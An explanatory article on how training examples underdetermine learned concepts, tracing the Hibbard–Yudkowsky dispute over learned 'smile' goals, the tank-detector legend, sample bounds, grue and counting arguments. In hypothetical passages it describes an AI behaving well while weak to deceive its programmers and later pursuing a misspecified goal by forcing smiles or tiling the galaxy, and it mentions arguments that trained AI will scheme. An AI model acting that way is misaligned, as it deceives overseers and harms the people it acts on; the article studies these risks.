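# Underdetermination of learned concept boundaries by training examples

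## Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

In machine learning, training examples underdetermine a concept when several concepts fit every example but differ on cases outside the examples. A system that has learned "smile" from photographs of people may have a concept that includes statues and cartoons or one that excludes them, since both fit the photographs. A concept's extension is the set of all cases, seen and unseen, to which it applies, and its boundary separates those cases from all others.

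In his online essay *Magical Categories* (August 2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this ordinary feature of learning becomes dangerous when engineers use a learned concept as the goal of a powerful machine. He was arguing against Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who in 2001 had suggested building machines that value human happiness and recognise it by its outward signs. The two had already argued about the idea by email in 2006.

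### Labels, rewards and utility

In supervised learning, programmers label each example with the answer they want, such as "smile" or "not a smile" for a photograph. A training algorithm then adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The system may match them perfectly by memorising the photographs, so programmers also test it on labelled examples that they kept out of training. A good score on this held-out set is evidence that the system has learned something that carries over to new photographs.

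That evidence is limited because the held-out examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples, so any coincidence present throughout the collection helps the system on both. If the cases the system encounters in use differ from the collection, which is known as distribution shift, the score does not guarantee that it will perform well on them.

In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a reward that depends on the result, and learns to repeat actions that led to more reward, so it doesn't need a label for each case. A utility function plays a similar role in decision theory. It assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an agent that maximises expected utility chooses the action with the highest average number, weighting each outcome by its probability. A faulty smile classifier on its own missorts some photographs. If engineers make its output the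 reward, or a term in the utility function, the machine works to bring about whatever falls inside the classifier's boundary, including things that nobody had in mind while labelling.

### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard expected people to build intelligent machines within about a century, and machines much more intelligent than people soon after. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected the best-known scheme for controlling them, Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human being. He argued that laws are ambiguous and that someone has to judge how they apply. He did not want to depend on the good faith of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

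Hibbard wanted values, which he called emotions, rather than laws to guide what the machine learned to do. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforced a machine's behaviour and human unhappiness discouraged it. The complex machines would also learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' learning programs already predicted prices, and those predictions would serve as values too.

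Hibbard saw some of the ways this could go wrong. A machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he modelled his proposal on a mother who values each child and puts her effort where it is needed. He also thought it very dangerous to give machines any values in their own interest. These precautions all concern what a machine does with its measurements of happiness. He treated the measuring itself as a skill the machine would learn through training.

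Three years later, in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard changed the design to two sets of learning processes that run side by side. The first set keeps learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and is reinforced when the people it currently recognises agree with it. The second set learns outward behaviour, and is reinforced by happiness as the first set currently defines it. Hibbard's reason was that the world changes, especially under the influence of intelligent machines, so a recogniser that kept learning would be safer than a fixed one. He did not make the change to address the danger that a recogniser might accept a counterfeit smile.

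### The dispute, from draft chapter to essay

On 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky asked several mailing lists for comments on two chapters he had written for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book the philosopher Nick Bostrom was editing (*Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky 2006). Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His chapter on AI quoted Hibbard's 2001 passage as an example of technical failure, alongside a possibly apocryphal story about an army neural network that learned to detect cloudy weather instead of tanks. Yudkowsky then asked whether a network trained on smiles would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human. If so, a superintelligence that used the network as its values might tile the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

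Hibbard objected in an email the next day, 5 June 2006, that he had never proposed to use networks like the army's, and that Yudkowsky was criticising an idea Hibbard had since replaced. He added that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that was more accurate than a human and would not be fooled by molecular smileys. He wrote that Yudkowsky should not assume an implementation so poor that it could not make "discriminations that are trivial to current humans".

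Yudkowsky did not accept that the choice of algorithm mattered. In Yudkowsky's email of 6 June 2006 he called the difficulty general to supervised learning and pointed out that Hibbard had exhibited no algorithm free of it. He saw no relevant difference between the 2001 and 2004 designs either. He had quoted the older passage, he explained, because the book's editors wanted him to name specific people and he wanted a peer-reviewed source. (Hibbard had presented the 2001 piece as a column that summarised a book draft.)

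In an email of 7 June 2006, Hibbard pressed Yudkowsky to say whether he was claiming that reinforcement learning cannot produce intelligence, or that it can but the intelligence will be unfriendly. Hibbard also said that he repudiated hard-wired recognition of humans and their emotions, though he was still not sure that hard-wiring would inevitably end badly. A superintelligence might work out that people would be happier if they could take other physical forms and still count as human, and might modify itself accordingly. But if designers were hoping for that, he reasoned, they might as well build in continuing learning from the start.

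Hibbard (2006) made his main charge most sharply in *Reply to AIRisk*, the web page he kept for his side of the dispute. He accused Yudkowsky of assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face. He called the two assumptions contradictory and attributed them to a "preference for drama over reason".

Yudkowsky kept the criticism in the chapter and promised a footnote that would direct readers to Hibbard's reply and mention the 2004 design. In the draft he dated 31 August 2006, he thanked Hibbard among his commenters. The chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press) as Yudkowsky (2008). Two essays followed on 24 August 2008. The first, *Unnatural Categories* (date from MinibearRex, *Seq Rerun Unnatural Categories*), named a kind of category whose boundary depends sensitively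 on the values of whoever draws it. In the second, *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky used that idea to criticize Hibbard's sentence about trivial discriminations.

### Telling apart and classifying

The answer to the charge of contradiction depends on what "distinguish" means. Yudkowsky had worked out this answer in his email of 12 June 2006 and repeated it in the essay. To discriminate between two images, in his sense, is to find that they are not identical. A computer can do this by comparing them pixel by pixel, with no information beyond the two images. To classify an image is to put it on one side or the other of a boundary. This takes information that the pixels do not contain, because an image is a positive example only relative to some concept.

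Yudkowsky granted that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley from a human smile, and could even tell apart two photographs of the same smile taken from slightly different angles. But he denied that it would therefore exclude the smiley from the category "smile", as Hibbard wanted. A machine can detect every difference between two objects and still classify both as smiles, as people do with a grin and a smirk.

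He illustrated the point with a toy data set. In the 2008 version the training examples are three smiles, labelled positive, and a handful of frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. The machine grows up into a superintelligence and meets new objects, among them galaxies, nanofactories (microscopic factories) and molecular smiley faces. Two ways of extending the labels look like this:

| Cases | When the machine meets them | Concept the user wants | Rival concept |
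|---|---|---|---|
| Three smiles | In training | Smile | Smile |
| Frowns, cats, a boat, a car | In training | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| A fourth smile | Later | Smile | Smile |
| More frowns and cats, galaxies, nanofactories | Later | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| Molecular smiley faces | Later | Not a smile | Smile |

The two concepts match on every training example, so perfect performance in training cannot show which one the machine has learned. They would also match on any held-out test made up of ordinary smiles, frowns and cats.

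The example had improved since the 2006 email, in which the negative cases were dogs, cats, boats and a car. A machine could have separated those from the smiles with the concept "human face", ignoring expression. The frowns in the later version rule out that concept, provided they are human frowns. They also make the rival concept more plausible, because the shape of the mouth now separates the positive cases from the nearest negative ones, and a smiley face has a mouth of the right shape.

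Yudkowsky concluded from the table that the concept a machine learns depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one concept over others that fit its examples equally well. He also concluded that the correct concept depends on the preferences of the person who supplied the labels. The data alone determine neither concept, and more computing power does not by itself make the machine's bias match the person's preferences. He thought Hibbard had missed this because people apply their own values so automatically that the wrong answer seems simply stupid to them.

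The distinction resolves the contradiction as Hibbard stated it, because a machine could control the galaxy and tell smileys from faces without error, yet still have the unwanted concept. The distinction does not show that any real learner would acquire that concept, and Hibbard argued that a capable one would not.

Hibbard made his argument in an email of 15 June 2006. He argued that people broadly agree on how to classify things, which is how they understand one another, and that they learned to do so from finite experience. A sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for classifying things as humans do would therefore learn to agree with them too, at least where a consensus exists. Hibbard allowed for ambiguous cases but did not think the molecular smiley was one, since nobody would call it a human. He had written that the machine should "recognize" emotions as accurately as any human,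 but he accepted Yudkowsky's suggestion that it was better to say the machine should classify in the same way humans do.

This position is stronger than the complaint about a poor implementation. If human agreement settles what counts as a smile, then the correct boundary depends on people, but it is also a fact about the world that a machine can investigate. Yudkowsky had already made two replies to this before Hibbard's email. The first was that the machine must also learn to recognise agreement, so tiny molecular speakers chirping approval could replace tiny molecular smiles. The second was that a young machine cannot fill the galaxy with smileys, so nobody corrects it for doing so, and by the time it can, the vast number of smileys far outweighs human frowns of protest.

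The argument from timing is weaker than it looks for the smiley itself, because programmers can label pictures of molecular smileys before any machine builds them. Hibbard rightly observed that even a simple network can learn the difference if someone trains it to. The argument has force for cases that nobody thinks of and so nobody adds to the training set. Yudkowsky wrote in the essay that people have not imagined most of the borderline cases the future could contain. The molecular smiley is an awkward stand-in for these cases, because naming it makes it easy to exclude. One commenter on the essay at the discussion site LessWrong accepted the general point but thought the smiley was an extremely implausible illustration of it.

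### A misplaced boundary and a wrong target

In the molecular smiley example, the machine counts as a smile something that its makers would not. Near the end of *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky describes another hypothetical case, in which the machine classifies smiles perfectly. Its concept covers exactly the human facial expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, and it appears to work. Once it has superintelligence and nanotechnology, it can wire a human face into a permanent smile and make copies of it.

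The machine in this story produces human smiles by force, and all of them fall within the boundary that Hibbard wanted. Smiles were worth pursuing only because they tend to accompany happiness in ordinary life, and the machine has found a way to get them without it. The mistake was choosing smiles as the goal, so more or better examples of smiles would not help, because the machine has already learned "smile" correctly.

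A LessWrong reader questioned one detail, arguing that if the machine values the number of smiles, the few it can get by pleasing its programmers are trivial beside the number it could later manufacture. A machine that understood this would behave well early on mainly to deceive the programmers. Good early behaviour would then be even weaker evidence, though this argument assumes a machine that already plans far ahead.

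Hibbard met a version of the wrong-target objection during the original exchange, when Robin Lee Powell, another subscriber to the mailing list, said that a machine built to make humans happy would find their pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied on 8 June 2006 that the machine should aim at long-term life satisfaction, not immediate pleasure. He said that most people recognise that satisfaction in those who are active, have love in their lives and do meaningful work, but would not recognise it in someone with permanently stimulated pleasure centres, and that the machine would recognise it as they do.

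Satisfaction is a better goal than smiles, but it is much harder to convey by example. A photograph shows whether someone is smiling, and most people who label it will agree. Whether a life is satisfying, or a friendship or a piece of work meaningful, is harder to label even in familiar cases, and a superintelligence could bring about kinds of life that no labeller has seen. Hibbard answered the objection about the target by moving from smiles to satisfaction, but this made his proposal depend more on the machine drawing the boundary where people would.

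## How many concepts fit the same examples

Yudkowsky counts the concepts that fit a set of labelled examples to argue that the examples leave the concept open. As a small example, suppose a learner describes every object by three yes/no attributes: whether it has an upward curve like a smiling mouth, whether it is alive, and whether the naked eye can see it. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of object. A programmer labels the four visible kinds and never thinks about the microscopic ones.

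| Object | Upward curve | Alive | Visible | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Smile |
| Smiling statue | Yes | No | Yes | Not a smile |
| Frowning person | No | Yes | Yes | Not a smile |
| Car | No | No | Yes | Not a smile |
| Curved microbe | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Molecular smiley face | Yes | No | No | None |
| Round microbe | No | Yes | No | None |
| Speck of dust | No | No | No | None |

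A concept here is a set of eight yes/no answers, one for each kind of object, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible concepts. Each label fixes one answer and halves the number of concepts that fit, so four labels leave 16, one for each possible combination of answers for the four microscopic objects. Eight of the 16 classify the molecular smiley as a smile. If the programmer also labelled the curved microbe, eight concepts would remain, and four of those would classify the smiley as a smile. For a learner that treats all concepts alike, a label on one object gives no information about any other.

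Real learners do not treat all concepts alike. Suppose this one can represent only concepts that, for each attribute, require it, forbid it or ignore it. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 concepts, or 28 with the concept that includes nothing. Only two of the 28, "curved and alive" and "curved, alive and visible", fit the labels. The first includes the curved microbe and the second does not, but both exclude the molecular smiley. The restriction therefore settles a case that the examples alone left open, although nobody chose it with smileys in mind. The exclusion also depends on the statue's label. Without that label, four concepts would fit, and one of them, "curved", would include the smiley.

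Yudkowsky worked through a similar case in an earlier essay, *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, with an example adapted from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*. A learner has to work out which days are good for tennis from the sky, temperature, humidity and wind. There are 24 kinds of day and therefore 2^24 = 16,777,216 concepts, but only 109 of them have the restricted form. With 40 yes/no attributes, there are more than a trillion kinds of object. An unrestricted learner would have to see every kind, but 64 examples could single out one restricted concept if each example ruled out half of the remaining concepts. However, a learner limited to restricted concepts can never learn "sunny or warm", no matter how many examples it sees.

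In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky applied the count to black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number 19,729 digits long. A concept either includes or excludes each image, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. A million labelled images halve that number a million times, which barely changes the exponent. For any image outside the million, half the remaining concepts include it and half exclude it. He concluded that a learner without inductive bias would need a label for every possible image.

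In Yudkowsky's example of smiles and molecular smileys, the training set has 11 objects, and the machine must then classify 11 new ones, including two galaxies and two molecular smileys. There are 2^11 = 2,048 ways to classify the new objects, and all of them fit the training labels. Yudkowsky wrote out two, which differ only on the smileys. Many concepts produce each of the 2,048 classifications, since concepts that agree on all 22 objects can still differ on others.

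Most of the 2,048 classifications are absurd. Some accept one galaxy as a smile and reject the other, and nobody expects a learner to arrive at that. But a learner could plausibly arrive at the concept that accepts the smileys, because a short rule, "has a mouth that curves upward", would produce it. The danger in the example comes from this one simple wrong concept, and it would be just as great without the other 2,046 classifications.

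### What a sample can guarantee

Learning theory has a standard result that explains why a modest number of examples can be enough. Let H be the finite set of concepts that a learner can represent, and |H| the number of concepts in it. The learner sees m labelled examples and picks any concept in H that matches them all. With probability at least 1 − δ, the concept it picks will misclassify at most a fraction ε of new cases, provided that

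m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

A concept that misclassifies more than a fraction ε of cases matches one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and matches m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such concepts, so the probability that any of them matches all m examples is below |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

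With the same 40 yes/no attributes, the restricted learner has about 1.2 × 10^19 concepts, and the bound requires 4,855 examples for at most 1% error with 99% confidence. Ten times as many concepts would add only about 230 examples, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of concepts. Yudkowsky's figure of 64 is smaller because he assumed that each example halves the remaining concepts, and the bound doesn't rely on that assumption. For the unrestricted learner, with 2^(2^40) concepts, the bound requires about 76 trillion examples, which is some 70 times the number of possible objects, so the bound is useless for that learner.

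The guarantee assumes that the training examples are independent random draws from one distribution, and ε measures the error only on further draws from that distribution. If the distribution contains photographs of people but no molecular smileys, a concept that counts smileys as smiles can have zero error, and more photographs of the same kind will not rule it out. Even if one example in a million were a smiley, a sample of 4,855 would have a 99.5% chance of containing none. A machine that then manufactures smileys also changes the distribution, so cases that were negligible in training can become most of what it deals with.

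People sometimes read such bounds as a proof of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simpler hypothesis. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* accepts the theorem but rejects this reading, because the razor concerns whether a hypothesis is true, while the theorem concerns how well it performs on further cases. Similarly, a learner can label "smile" correctly in every case the training distribution produces without having the concept that the labeller meant.

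### Held-out tests and the tank story

Held-out tests have the same limit. Two concepts that agree on every case in a test get the same score, however large the test is. A test can therefore distinguish "smile" from "smile or molecular smiley" only if it includes a molecular smiley.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with a version of the story of the army's tank detector, in which researchers take 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks. They train a network on half of each set until it classifies all of them correctly, and it then classifies the other half without a mistake. That is respectable evidence, since a network with an error rate above 3% would get 100 random cases right less than 5% of the time. But on the Pentagon's own photographs, the network does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty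 forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

In his 2006 email to Hibbard, Yudkowsky reversed the story. If the researchers had wanted a weather detector and had used the same photographs and labels with a slightly different algorithm, they might have been dismayed to get a tank detector. The photographs don't determine which network is right.

The story is probably untrue. Yudkowsky warned that he had never found its source. The writer Gwern Branwen later looked for one and, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions going back to 1992 that contradict one another on almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the clue is clouds, shadows, the time of day or the film processing. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman considered a widely reused data set as the origin but ruled it out because Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had already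 printed the story in 1992 and called it a legend.

Branwen's best candidate for the source of the rumour is a question from an audience member. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, told Yudkowsky by email in 2013 that about fifty years earlier he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on a network trained to find tanks. He had suggested to the speaker that the network was only telling a bright picture from a dim one. Branwen found no sign that anyone confirmed this. He thinks the talk probably concerned work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall at Philco-Ford, whose 1964 paper mentions no such failure. An earlier report on the project described a processing step that removes differences in overall brightness. The Army then classified the project's final reports, so the researchers could not publish results that might have countered the rumour.

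Better-documented cases are less dramatic. Branwen cites a 2011 study in which Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a classifier to recognise cars in one public collection of photographs and tested it on another. Its accuracy fell from 57% to 36%, a serious loss, but the classifier had still learned something about cars. Branwen concludes that biased data sets are a real problem, but that the tank story exaggerates it.

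The logical point does not depend on the story, and Yudkowsky extended it from classifiers to machines that act. During development, a machine's makers can observe it only in situations that arise while it is weak and supervised. If the machine learns a concept that differs from theirs only in situations that arise later, it will pass every test they run during development. He therefore held that good behaviour in a machine's "childhood" does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards.

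The argument removes a statistical guarantee, but good behaviour can still be evidence. Someone who knew which concepts the learner tends to prefer could learn a good deal from watching it behave well. In the story, photographs from outside the original collection exposed the fault immediately. Testers can run the same kind of check in any new circumstances they can produce in advance, but not in those that only a superintelligence could bring about.

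### Goodman's grue

When the Dreyfus brothers retold the tank story, they remarked that one could equally well say the network had been using a different definition all along, and that the difference had only just come to light. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had turned this possibility into a general puzzle in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue" for any object that is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before it. If the date is still to come, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the observations equally well, but they imply different colors for any emerald first examined after the date.

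Goodman argued that whether "grue" seems contrived for mentioning a date depends on the words one starts with. The word "bleen" reverses "grue": it applies to blue objects examined before the date and to green objects not examined before it. Someone who grew up with these two words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", so "green" would seem contrived to them. Goodman's own solution was to favor "green" because people have used it successfully in many past predictions and have not used "grue".

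The attributes a learning machine starts with determine which concepts are simple for it, as vocabulary does in Goodman's argument. In the case with eight objects, "curved and alive" was a simple concept only because the programmer had supplied "alive" as an attribute. The molecular smiley is in one way a harder case than the emerald, because "anything with a mouth that curves upward" is simple in ordinary language too, whereas people reject "grue" at once as a strange way to sort stones. A preference for simple concepts therefore does not obviously exclude the molecular smiley.

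### Whether the count predicts anything

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that it implicitly relies on counting concepts to argue against good generalisation, and that such arguments are wrong or at least irrelevant. He thought Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic about inductive biases, and his evidence included one of the essay's own examples. Yudkowsky had ridiculed the idea of making a chess player by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves, and another reader had pointed out that Stockfish, a leading chess program, now uses a neural network trained on board positions.

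Chess is an easy case, though, because the rules define a win exactly, programmers can generate as many labelled positions as they like, and the positions that come up in play resemble the ones in training. It shows that training on examples can produce a useful concept, but it has little bearing on cases unlike any in the training set.

Belrose and Pope (2024) made the objection more precise in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They were disputing a different conclusion, that trained AI systems will probably scheme against people because more of the possible goals lead to scheming than to honest cooperation. They parodied the reasoning using an experiment in which researchers trained a network on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every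 pair. The training problems fix only 992 answers, and almost all the remaining assignments give wrong answers to nearly every new problem. If training picked among them at random, the network would be useless on new problems, but networks trained this way do learn to add.

Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to answer the objection that bad assignments should not count because a network cannot represent most of them. Goldstein's team rewarded networks during training for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on their training data but no better than chance on a test. Their internal settings were close to those of an ordinarily trained network, which scored 98.5% on the test. Ordinary training therefore avoided bad concepts that the network could have represented with similar settings.

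Belrose and Pope traced the error to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an online essay, illustrates this with a paradox from the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, in which one draws an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and a random chord of the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

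Some readers of Belrose and Pope, including the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, defended counting but said one should count the programs or network settings that produce each concept, because simple concepts have more of them. In a memory of 1,000 bits, for example, a rule for addition that takes up 100 bits leaves 900 free, so 2^900 settings of the memory contain it. A table of memorised answers that takes up 900 bits leaves 100 free, so only 2^100 settings contain it. The rule has 2^800 times as many settings as the table, so this method predicts that the learner will generalise. Another reader objected that simplicity then explained the whole result, and asked what the counting added. The objection seems fair, since changing what one counts reverses the result.

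The sample bound can be adjusted similarly by giving each concept h a weight P(h) before seeing any data, with weights that sum to at most one. The term ln|H| then becomes ln(1/P(h)), so the bound depends on the concept's weight rather than on the number of possible concepts. For a concept with a weight of 2^−100, the bound is 7,392 examples for 1% error at 99% confidence. The guarantee still applies only to cases from the training distribution.

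Yudkowsky had made much the same point in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, where he wrote that "learning doesn't just rely on inductive bias, it is nearly all inductive bias", because a learner rules out far more concepts before seeing any data than the data ever rule out. He recommended drawing simple boundaries for that reason. A network that learns to add is consistent with his argument in *Magical Categories*, because he did not say that the machine would choose between the two classifications at random, and the network's inductive bias happens to favour addition.

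Turner's criticism has more force against another claim in the essay, that the gap between the machine's induction and the user's goals "is not trivial to cross". The count doesn't support that claim. It shows that something besides the examples has to select the concept, but not how often a real learner selects the one that people want. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* makes a similar point in reply to a reader. Only a tiny fraction of the sets of DNA that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it isn't hard for a selection process to produce legs. The same source still gives counting some weight as evidence, but less the further the counted possibilities are from the way developers actually train a system.

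The addition experiment is also limited, because its new problems were four-digit sums like the ones in training. Success on them shows that training avoids arbitrary concepts, but not which of two simple concepts a network will pick when both fit. Belrose and Pope also cite John Miller and colleagues, who found that performance in training predicts performance on test sets that look fairly different. This is better evidence about distribution shift, but an average score can stay high while a system gets one rare kind of case wrong every time. Belrose and Pope call it an open question which learned patterns gain influence in unfamiliar situations. A network trained on smiles might learn "a mouth that curves upward" or something closer to what people mean. Which one it prefers depends on its inductive bias, which researchers have to find out by experiment.

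## Why the boundary of a valued concept depends on values

A person who rejects the molecular smiley is choosing between concepts that fit the examples, as a machine must. Yudkowsky held that the person's values determine which concept they choose. He argued for this in *Unnatural Categories*, mostly through examples, starting with categories that seem to involve no values.

### From bleggs to true happiness

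"Blegg" is Yudkowsky's invented word for an object that is blue or purple, egg-shaped, furred and flexible. Because these properties occur together, someone who sees a purple egg can predict, before touching it, that it will bend. People need the category to make such predictions, and if they drew its boundary badly, they would find out because their predictions would fail.

"Poison" is less straightforward, because hemlock and cyanide share no visible feature that distinguishes them from carrots and water. Poisons are alike in their effect on someone who takes them. Being able to kill is not enough to make something a poison, since a ton of carrots could crush a person to death. Whether a substance is poisonous also depends on who takes it. At ordinary doses, the theobromine in chocolate is harmless to people but can kill a dog. Still, if everyone agrees on what counts as dead, an experiment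 can settle whether a substance is a fatal poison.

Yudkowsky then imagined two poisons that put this agreement in doubt. One destroys a kidney, and the other destroys most of the brain but leaves enough for the body to keep breathing while a hospital feeds it. People call the first poison dangerous but the second fatal. Yudkowsky argued that they make this distinction because they care more about the brain, not because prediction requires it.

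The contrast is less clean than he made it. A learner interested only in prediction would probably also separate the two victims, because losing most of the brain changes nearly everything one could predict about a person's behaviour, while losing one kidney changes little. But it would have less reason to group the brain-damaged patient with the dead, since her heart beats, her wounds heal, and many biological predictions about living people hold for her. People who call the poison fatal have judged that predictions about her behaviour matter more than these biological ones.

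The real case of Terri Schiavo was harder. Schiavo, an American woman, suffered severe brain damage in 1990 and never recovered, though she kept breathing. Her husband fought her parents in court over whether doctors should keep feeding her through a tube. In 2005 a judge had the feeding stopped, and she died. If a poison had put her in that state, whether it was lethal would depend on whether she was still a person. A brain scan could not settle that unless people had already agreed which facts about a brain matter. Yudkowsky objected to using definitions to avoid the moral argument, whether by calling her a person because she had human DNA or by saying she was not one because her cortex had wasted away.

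He thought the concept of "true happiness" depended even more on values. Someone with an electrode permanently stimulating their pleasure centre may closely resemble a happy person. He said that whether people call this true happiness tends to depend on whether they think that kind of pleasure is good.

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary speakers use "happiness" like this. Five studies in *True happiness* (Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues, 2017) found that moral judgements about a person's life affect whether people, including academic researchers, call that person happy. Others dispute the interpretation, suggesting that people take extreme wickedness as a sign of psychological disturbance and so infer that the person feels worse. In further experiments, participants read about characters who wronged outsiders with their own society's approval. Most were less willing to say that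 such a character had a good life, but no less willing to say the character was happy. If that result is right, "a good life" fits Yudkowsky's description better than "happiness" does.

His argument, put as premises and a conclusion, runs roughly as follows:

1. People group things partly by how much they matter, so that they can choose between outcomes.
2. In familiar cases, the features that matter usually occur together with features that don't, so either would give the same classification.
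3. In some unfamiliar cases these features come apart, and the facts alone do not settle which of them the classification should follow.
4. People settle such cases by consulting what they value, sometimes through moral arguments they have never needed before.
5. Therefore the boundary of a valued concept depends on the values of whoever draws it, and someone who knows only the facts and the familiar classifications may put it in the wrong place.

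Yudkowsky called concepts like this unnatural categories, and he thought moral argument exists to draw and redraw their boundaries. He did not mean that the concepts are worthless or that any boundary is as good as another.

### Paperclips as tools and as a goal

"Paperclip" looks like an easy concept to teach. Someone unsure whether an odd piece of bent wire is a paperclip can try to hold papers together with it. This test works because people want paperclips only as a means to something else, and that purpose settles doubtful cases.

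Yudkowsky asked what would happen if someone valued paperclips for their own sake and wanted a machine to fill the universe with them. The owner shows the machine many paperclips, along with near misses such as staples, and then tests it on new objects. It classifies them well, so the owner makes the learned concept the machine's goal. Later the machine considers making paperclip shapes out of a few molecules, which the owner never thought of. Yudkowsky supposed that an owner who had thought of them would have agonised for a while and decided that they were not real paperclips. The machine makes them anyway. Testing whether they hold paper would not help it decide, because the owner doesn't want paperclips for that purpose.

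A reader of the essay explained why people don't notice the difficulty in ordinary use. People form their concepts around what they find in their surroundings, so two speakers can draw different boundaries and still pick out the same objects. If the surroundings change, they can form new concepts. A machine's goal, however, has to apply correctly to things that do not yet exist, including anything the machine might decide to make.

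To settle where a boundary lies, the machine could ask its owner and treat a "yes" as the test. Yudkowsky responded with the hint that "ask", "me" and "say yes" are also categories with boundaries. He had made a similar point to Hibbard, that a machine would have to learn to recognise agreement. This is an objection to making approval the goal, and it doesn't show that a machine whose goal is to get the concept right would learn nothing by asking.

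The same object can also fall inside or outside a concept's boundary depending on the task. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky observed that someone sorting artworks might say the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although she is only paint. Hibbard excluded the molecular smiley from "smile" because he was describing what he wanted a superintelligence to produce. Someone sorting pictures by expression might count a smiley face as a smile.

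### Considerations that leave no trace in the labels

When people label photographs, they apply a concept to each one. Yudkowsky called the labels a shadow that the concept casts on the data, and a learner has to infer the concept from them. He argued that if a consideration played no part in the labelling, the labels contain no information about it, so the learner cannot recover it by induction.

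His example was a collection of photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece. Suppose one labeller thinks a person is alive as long as the body breathes, and another thinks a person is alive as long as the brain can support a mind. The two conditions always go together in the photographs, so the labellers give identical labels, but they would disagree about Schiavo.

Bayes' rule shows exactly what the photographs contribute. Let A be the hypothesis that the first labeller supplied the labels and B the hypothesis that the second did. Then

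P(A | labels) / P(B | labels) = [P(labels | A) / P(labels | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

Both hypotheses give the labels the same probability, so the fraction in brackets equals 1 and the labels do not change the odds. More photographs of the same kind would not change them either. The learner's inductive bias may still favour one hypothesis, but the labels provide no evidence for it over the other.

The argument needs one correction. The second labeller was thinking about minds, so minds did play a part in producing the labels. The labels don't show this because thinking about minds rather than breath never changed one. The argument should therefore depend on whether a consideration affected the data, not on whether a labeller thought about it.

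Arbital's online reference article *Value-laden* restates the argument with an example in which programmers teach a machine the category "person". They label rocks, shoes and cats as non-persons and three named humans as persons, and tell the machine to check with them about chimpanzees and dolphins. They forget about human brains frozen in the hope of later revival. By many simple measures a frozen brain is more like a rock than a human being, so a simple category that fits the labels will probably exclude it. The programmers would want the machine to be careful with frozen brains, for reasons that never arose with rocks or shoes.

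A machine that represented objects by their cell structure might classify the frozen brain as human, but only by luck, because the labels were equally consistent with classifying by movement or warmth.

The article also proposes a way to avoid learning such a boundary. Suppose a machine is to cure cancer without important side effects. A 5% rise in a thyroid hormone may not matter to the patient, while a 5% rise in serotonin that alters her mood does, and only someone who knows what people care about can tell the difference. "Important" is therefore a concept that depends on the choice of utility function, as Yudkowsky described in *Humean degree of freedom*. The wider category "any side effect" includes all the important ones and may be much simpler to describe. A machine could keep all side effects to a minimum and check the remaining ones with a person, but it would also avoid or ask about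 many changes that nobody minds.

### Data that contain moral arguments

A photograph doesn't show why it was given its label, but Greek writing often gives reasons. In Plato's *Phaedo*, a friend asks Socrates how to bury him, and Socrates replies that they will be burying only his body, not him. An author who thought a person was simply a breathing body would be less likely to write that passage than one who located the person in the mind or soul, so the fraction in brackets in the equation above would no longer equal 1. The passage is therefore evidence about how its author would regard a breathing body without a mind, even though no Greek had seen a patient like Schiavo.

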